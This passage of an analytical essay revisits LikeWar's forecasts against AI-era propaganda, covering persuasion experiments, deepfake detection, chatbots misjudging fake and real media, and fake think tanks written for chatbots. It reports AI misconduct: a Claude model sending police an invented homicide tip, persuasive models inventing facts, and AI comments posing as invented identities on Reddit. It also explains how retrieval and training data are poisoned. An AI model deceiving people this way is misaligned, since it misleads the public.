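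They agree on reach. The typical account the contractor found got one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, each with tens of thousands of followers, which wrote much of the material the others passed on.

Neither study asked readers what they thought of the writing, but *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, did. It examined DCWeekly, a site in a Russian propaganda network. The site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, and its daily output more than doubled. Americans in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones, so the propagandists' gain was in productivity.

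LikeWar described botnets that would talk among themselves, and this has happened on a small scale. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation, Sneer Review, had generated both posts and the replies to them. Nobody has shown that the operation moved a topic up any platform's rankings.

Other propagandists use AI out of public view. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) draws on Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which found that Iranian state propagandists planned the funeral of the Supreme Leader with help from the chatbot Claude, and also had it draft a doctrine for influence campaigns. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to write articles. Singer and Brooking imagined chatbots arguing with strangers in public, but these propagandists used Claude for the kind of work they might give a junior employee. Platforms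 have more trouble noticing this use because a real person's account may post the text.

### Whether conversation changes minds

Chessen thought that humans alone could not compete with MADCOMs that tailored each message to its target. Researchers have since tested separately how well conversation persuades people and whether tailoring helps.

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. It involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about three points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive set-up the researchers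 could build moved people by almost 16 points on average. More than a third of the effect of conversation remained a month later.

Those effects are large for political persuasion, where an advertisement may shift opinion by a point or less. But personalisation added less than half a point on average. Instructing a model to pack its argument with facts added much more, as did training it specifically to persuade. Many of the facts were wrong, and the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

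The tailoring that made the MADCOM sound so sinister contributed very little in the experiment, which weakens the case for a personal narrative for everyone. A firm with years of someone's posts might tailor better than researchers with a questionnaire, and it could also use its profiles to decide whom to approach, which the experiment didn't test. Still, a propagandist would get most of the benefit from a chatbot with one good argument, even without tailoring.

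The participants were also paid to talk. An operator on social media has to find people who will argue with a stranger for several minutes, and the Iranian comments show how hard that is. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by using r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Over several months ending in March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The AI posed as a rape victim in one thread and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in another. The draft paper reported that the AI changed members' minds at three to six times the human rate, that no member raised a suspicion of AI, and that tailored comments did barely better than untailored ones. Moderators and Reddit were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish. Few places online are as favourable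 to persuasion, so the rate wouldn't carry over to an ordinary argument on X. But the AI did pass as human among people who didn't know a test was going on.

### Changing the subject

Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues at Clemson argued in a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, that persuasion may be the wrong thing to measure. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and uses social media influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them without knowing the source.

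The researchers tracked each invented story by a word that had rarely appeared in posts about Zelensky before. Hardly anyone mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together, for example, until the campaign claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of the firm's jewellery, and nobody can retell that story without naming Cartier. The researchers measured what share of the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky also contained the word, and compared the weeks before and after each story appeared. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed two of the researchers about the results in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Across 11 stories in a year and a half, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelensky on X in the following week concerned the invented story. The researchers also traced the stories in Google searches, which suggests that some people were curious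 enough to look them up.

Linvill argues that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A count of posts can also include those that mock or debunk a story. And the 11 stories were well documented, so they probably did better than most of the campaign's inventions.

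The study is even weaker as evidence about AI, because influencers spread these stories and the figures don't separate what machines wrote from what people wrote. The 8% figure supports LikeWar's main argument, that propagandists compete for attention, rather than its forecast about machines.

### "Never need to revolt"

On page 256 of LikeWar, Singer and Brooking write that if machines come to manipulate what people see and how they think online, they will have conquered the human mind and may "never need to revolt". This warning combines two dangers that need different defences. One is that a government may use machines to manipulate another country's citizens, in which case the defence is to stop the people giving the orders. The other is that machines may steer people towards ends that no human chose. There would then be nobody to sanction or arrest, because the fault would lie in how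 the machines work.

The operations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Graphika have exposed are all cases of people manipulating other people. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial group for hire. The Russians in Latin America wrote memos to impress their bosses. If GoLaxy's documents are genuine, they describe a product built to serve a government's interests. The persuasion experiments are slightly less clear-cut. A person told the model to persuade, but its training determined how it did so, and it produced falsehoods that nobody had asked for.

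An AI has carried out at least one small deception that no human wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through their public form, as Bot Mutiny also reports. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was an accident, with no sign of a plan to change what anyone in Philadelphia believed. Researchers have yet to document an influence operation that a machine began for its own purposes.

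## AI as detector, moderator and source of news

After warning that machines might conquer the human mind, Singer and Brooking suggested that neural networks trained to spot forgeries could protect people from the networks that make them (pp. 256-257).

Singer was less sure that internet companies would want to help. In a 2018 interview with the technology site OODA Loop, he called the companies "conflicted", because chatbots that can trick people are also useful for marketing and make help desks cheaper. He thought the government might have to step in, and spoke warmly of Senator Mark Warner's proposal, which LikeWar doesn't mention, to make bots identify themselves. This conflict of interest has since grown much stronger. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's companies now make image generators, run the platforms where people post the images, and offer chatbots that people ask whether the images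 are real.

### How a forger and a detector train each other

The book's hope came from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). It consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator examines a picture and gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Training repeats four steps many thousands of times:

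1. The generator makes a batch of pictures from new random numbers.
2. The discriminator scores them, along with a batch of real photographs.
3. Software adjusts the discriminator's connections so that real photographs score closer to 1 and fakes closer to 0.
4. Software adjusts the generator's connections in the direction that would have earned its fakes higher scores.

The generator never sees a real photograph. It improves only through the discriminator's scores.

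Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best that any discriminator could do against a given generator. If it sees equal numbers of real and fake pictures, its ideal output for a picture x is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where p_real(x) is how often such a picture occurs among the real ones, and p_fake(x) is how often it occurs among the fakes. Imagine a discriminator that can notice only mismatched earrings, which appear in 1% of real portraits and 9% of fake ones. When it sees a mismatched pair, D = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the portrait has a 10% chance of being real. That low score pushes the generator to match its earrings more often. Once only 1% of its portraits have the fault, D = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, and earrings no longer help. If the generator gets everything else right too, p_fake equals p_real for every picture, D is always 1/2, and the discriminator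 might as well toss a coin.

This is a problem for the book's hope, because the detector in a GAN (the discriminator) is there to train the generator that makes the fakes, and perfect training would leave the detector useless. But that result assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and real training is never perfect. A real generator has learned to fool only its own discriminator, so a different detector may pick up something the discriminator missed, such as regular patterns in the pixels. Investigators can also compare the picture with other photographs of the same place or phone the person in it.

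By 2022 the best-known image generators had mostly moved from GANs to diffusion models. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real pictures, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Training a GAN produces a detector as a by-product, but a diffusion model is trained without one, so engineers who want to catch its pictures have to collect examples and train a detector separately, often after the model is already in use.

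### Detectors on real fakes

Detectors tend to do well on the collections of fakes that researchers built to test them, and much worse on fakes from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of the leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests, a drop large enough to bring even a nearly perfect detector close to 0.5.

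Commercial detectors did better, as did those the researchers trained further on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. The test may have been harder than everyday use because some items came from users of a detection service, who tend to submit what they can't judge themselves. The test is also two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since.

Most people can't reliably recognise images from recent AI models by eye. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that American adults recognised pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate was 54%, close to the 50% in Goodfellow's formula.

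### The Brennan Center's tests

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a test of how well that works, run before the 2026 midterms by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. The testers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting, drawing on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some small mistakes. Claude, for instance, rejected the idea that one bribed official could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

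The chatbots did much worse with pictures, video and audio. The testers used AI tools to make false election material, including a person stuffing a drop box with mail ballots, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. They then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even for images they had made themselves. They probably did worse here because they can draw on years of fact-checks about rigged voting machines, but nobody has written about a newly made picture.

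California's AI Transparency Act could help. It requires companies to label the images they generate with embedded data about their origin, and to offer free tools for detecting synthetic media. But the chatbots again failed to spot AI-generated images after the law took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most of them don't check for the labels. That should be easier to fix than their poor visual detection, since reading a label doesn't require judging pixels. However, forgers can remove labels or use tools that never add them.

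In October the Brennan Center repeated its tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for election fraud scenes with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Visible watermarks make pictures less attractive to customers, so Google's change may be an example of the conflict of interest that Singer described.

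### Police and volunteers

LikeWar gave a date for only one prediction, that by 2028 every large internet company would police its platform with neural networks while other neural networks tried to evade them. This was close to the industry's plan. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that he expected AI to handle some of the nuances of hate speech within five to ten years.

The first half of the prediction has already come true for many kinds of content. Automated systems are the first to flag the great majority of videos that Google removes from YouTube. Meta uses them against terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and X uses them against spam and child abuse material. Some of this automation doesn't need a neural network. A platform can catch copies of a known terrorist video by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints.

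In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and rely on volunteers to write notes on false posts, as X does. Zuckerberg called the programme's fact-checkers too politically biased. X has let AI programs draft Community Notes since 2025, but people still decide which notes appear. X also says it will suspend users from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they post AI-generated war videos without saying so. Brookings points out that X enforces this using metadata, which users can remove, and Community Notes, which are rarely displayed.

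The difficulty was technical as well as political. Suppose one video in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine videos. Out of 10,000 videos, it will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine ones. A company that deleted everything flagged would remove about five genuine videos for every fake. Even a perfect detector would miss real footage with a false caption, which made up most of the false content in the June 2025 war.

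In a crisis, a company can reassign its staff but can't order volunteers to turn up, and the rule for displaying a note stays the same no matter how urgently a falsehood needs correcting. Few volunteers have specialist detection tools, and Brookings found that the share of notes rated helpful is falling.

Less evidence supports the second half of the prediction, that some networks would evade the networks policing them. GoLaxy's leaked documents describe personas designed to avoid detection, but the exposed operations mostly relied on people to run and disguise their accounts.

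### From search results to answers

In chapter 9 (p. 261), Singer and Brooking described the information environment as increasingly stable. Singer told OODA Loop that social media had reached "a kind of adolescence", with less turnover, because people had become enmeshed in the big networks and companies such as Facebook bought up their rivals. He was mostly right about the companies, although TikTok soon became a large exception.

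The bigger change came from outside social media, as people began going to AI to find out what had happened. LikeWar did not consider this use and described AI only as posting on social networks or moderating them. *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that 42% of American adults now use chatbots to search for information and that most AI queries end without a click on any source.

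A language model's training ends before today's news, so a chatbot's software searches the web to answer questions about current events. It adds the text of some pages to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. Propagandists can therefore influence answers by publishing pages that the search finds, or by filling the web with text that companies will use to train later models.

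### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a young man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. The account used the name of Zyon Lewis, a real former pupil of Talarico's. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that its staff phoned Lewis the next day. He said the man in the video was not him, called it "very bad AI", and said that Talarico had been a great teacher who never harmed him. In this case, his denial matched the result from Hive's commercial detector, which rated the two clips in the post as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

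More than 850,000 people watched the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to the Russian campaign Storm-1516, which in 2024 had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, though the pages it cited didn't mention the accusation. A bare "yes" would have been literally true but misleading, so a good answer had to explain that the accuser was fake.

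The story had created a data void, a subject that people are searching for but reliable sources have not yet covered, so the chatbots had little reliable information to draw on. Propagandists exploited data voids in search engines for years. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or got lucky. Nobody has reported how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico, so the 850,000 views on X remain the only measure of the story's reach.

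Chatbots do better when a falsehood has been around for longer. In July, journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the chatbots, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's.

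NPR's test doesn't show much about the first day of a story, because NewsGuard had already published a fact-check of every falsehood in the test. But published corrections don't always help, since Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content both before and after the charity had written about it.

### Grok and the Netanyahu videos

Whereas chatbots in the Talarico case treated something false as true, Grok, the chatbot built into X, treated real footage as fake during the Iran war. On 12 March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu gave a televised press briefing, and a blurry still from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. People who already believed rumours of his death took this as proof that the briefing was AI-generated. Fact-checkers quickly showed that the extra finger was the edge of his palm. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), an article for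 the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reports that Grok nevertheless assured users that he had six fingers and called this a classic sign of AI.

Netanyahu responded on 15 March with a video from a café near Jerusalem, where he ordered coffee and held up his hands. Grok called that a deepfake too. Users complained that the coffee didn't spill, and some wrote Community Notes repeating the theories. The next day he posted a video of himself chatting outdoors, and a note called it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, probably because of video compression. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee. According to NDTV, Huckabee then had to correct Grok about that meeting as well, saying he had been there.

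The human rights organisation WITNESS sent the café video to three independent teams, which found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged it very likely authentic. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the detection company GetReal Security also found no sign of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Older methods were more decisive. The shelves and beams matched those in a 2025 video of the café, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. The AI Incident Database records that Reuters verified the place and date.

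The rumour had already been spreading for several days before Grok's first mistake, and no one has measured how many people Grok convinced. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count includes jokes and denials.

In 2018, the year LikeWar came out, law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the underlying problem, which they called the liar's dividend. It is the advantage gained by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. Singer and Brooking worried mainly about people believing forgeries, but the liar's dividend works even if nobody makes one. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that AI provides an "instant alibi" when real footage shows a missile strike on civilians. Human rights groups have begun to authenticate such footage before anyone challenges it.

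Besides its errors about Netanyahu, Grok wrongly placed footage of a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv and dismissed a real photograph of the fire as AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September it repeatedly labelled as real an altered photograph of Donald Trump's dinner for Xi Jinping, which ChatGPT and Gemini rejected. A tool that calls real images fake and fake images real, and sounds equally sure each time, is worse than no tool for someone who can't check its answers.

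### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing on 6 August 2026. It looked like an American think tank, but a small disclaimer at the foot of its website disclosed that a firm called Piro had created it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports in nine days, totalling more than 560,000 words. The reports averaged about 4,500 words, far more than most people will read about a question such as "What Caused the Displacement of Palestinians in 1948?"

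The reports were probably written for AI chatbots to read. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* notes that many titles resemble questions to a chatbot, and that the reports use footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone, which language models tend to favour. Piro, which has received $900,000 from Israel for its work, advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The detection program GPTZero rated 11 of 12 sampled reports as AI-written with high confidence. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record, and some of the reports do contradict the Israeli government's claims.

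The disclaimer makes the site less secretive than the Iranians' use of imaginary reporters, but people who read a chatbot's summary of the site may never see the disclaimer.

No one has shown that the Hanover Institute changed any chatbot's answers, but there is better evidence that the method can work. The Cipher Brief describes a Chinese state television investigation in which researchers flooded the web with invented reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Within hours, chatbots were recommending it. But an invented product is a complete data void, since no honest page mentions it. Israel and Gaza are among the most written-about subjects in the world, so 124 reports have far more competition.

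Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda differ for a similar reason. In 2025 NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network about a third of the time, but academic researchers put the figure at about 5% and found that the failures clustered in data voids, topics with little reliable coverage online. Russian propagandists evidently think the effort is worthwhile. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, describe "Project 2026", a plan to create Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape the information AI systems later draw on.

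These sites also complicate LikeWar's advice to leave a page and check it against others, because a propagandist who controls the encyclopedia, the newspaper and the think tank can supply all the confirmation a hurried reader wants. A chatbot may still help such a reader. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field, partly because they can find a correction that exists only in Turkish. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and answer again, because the second answer is usually better.
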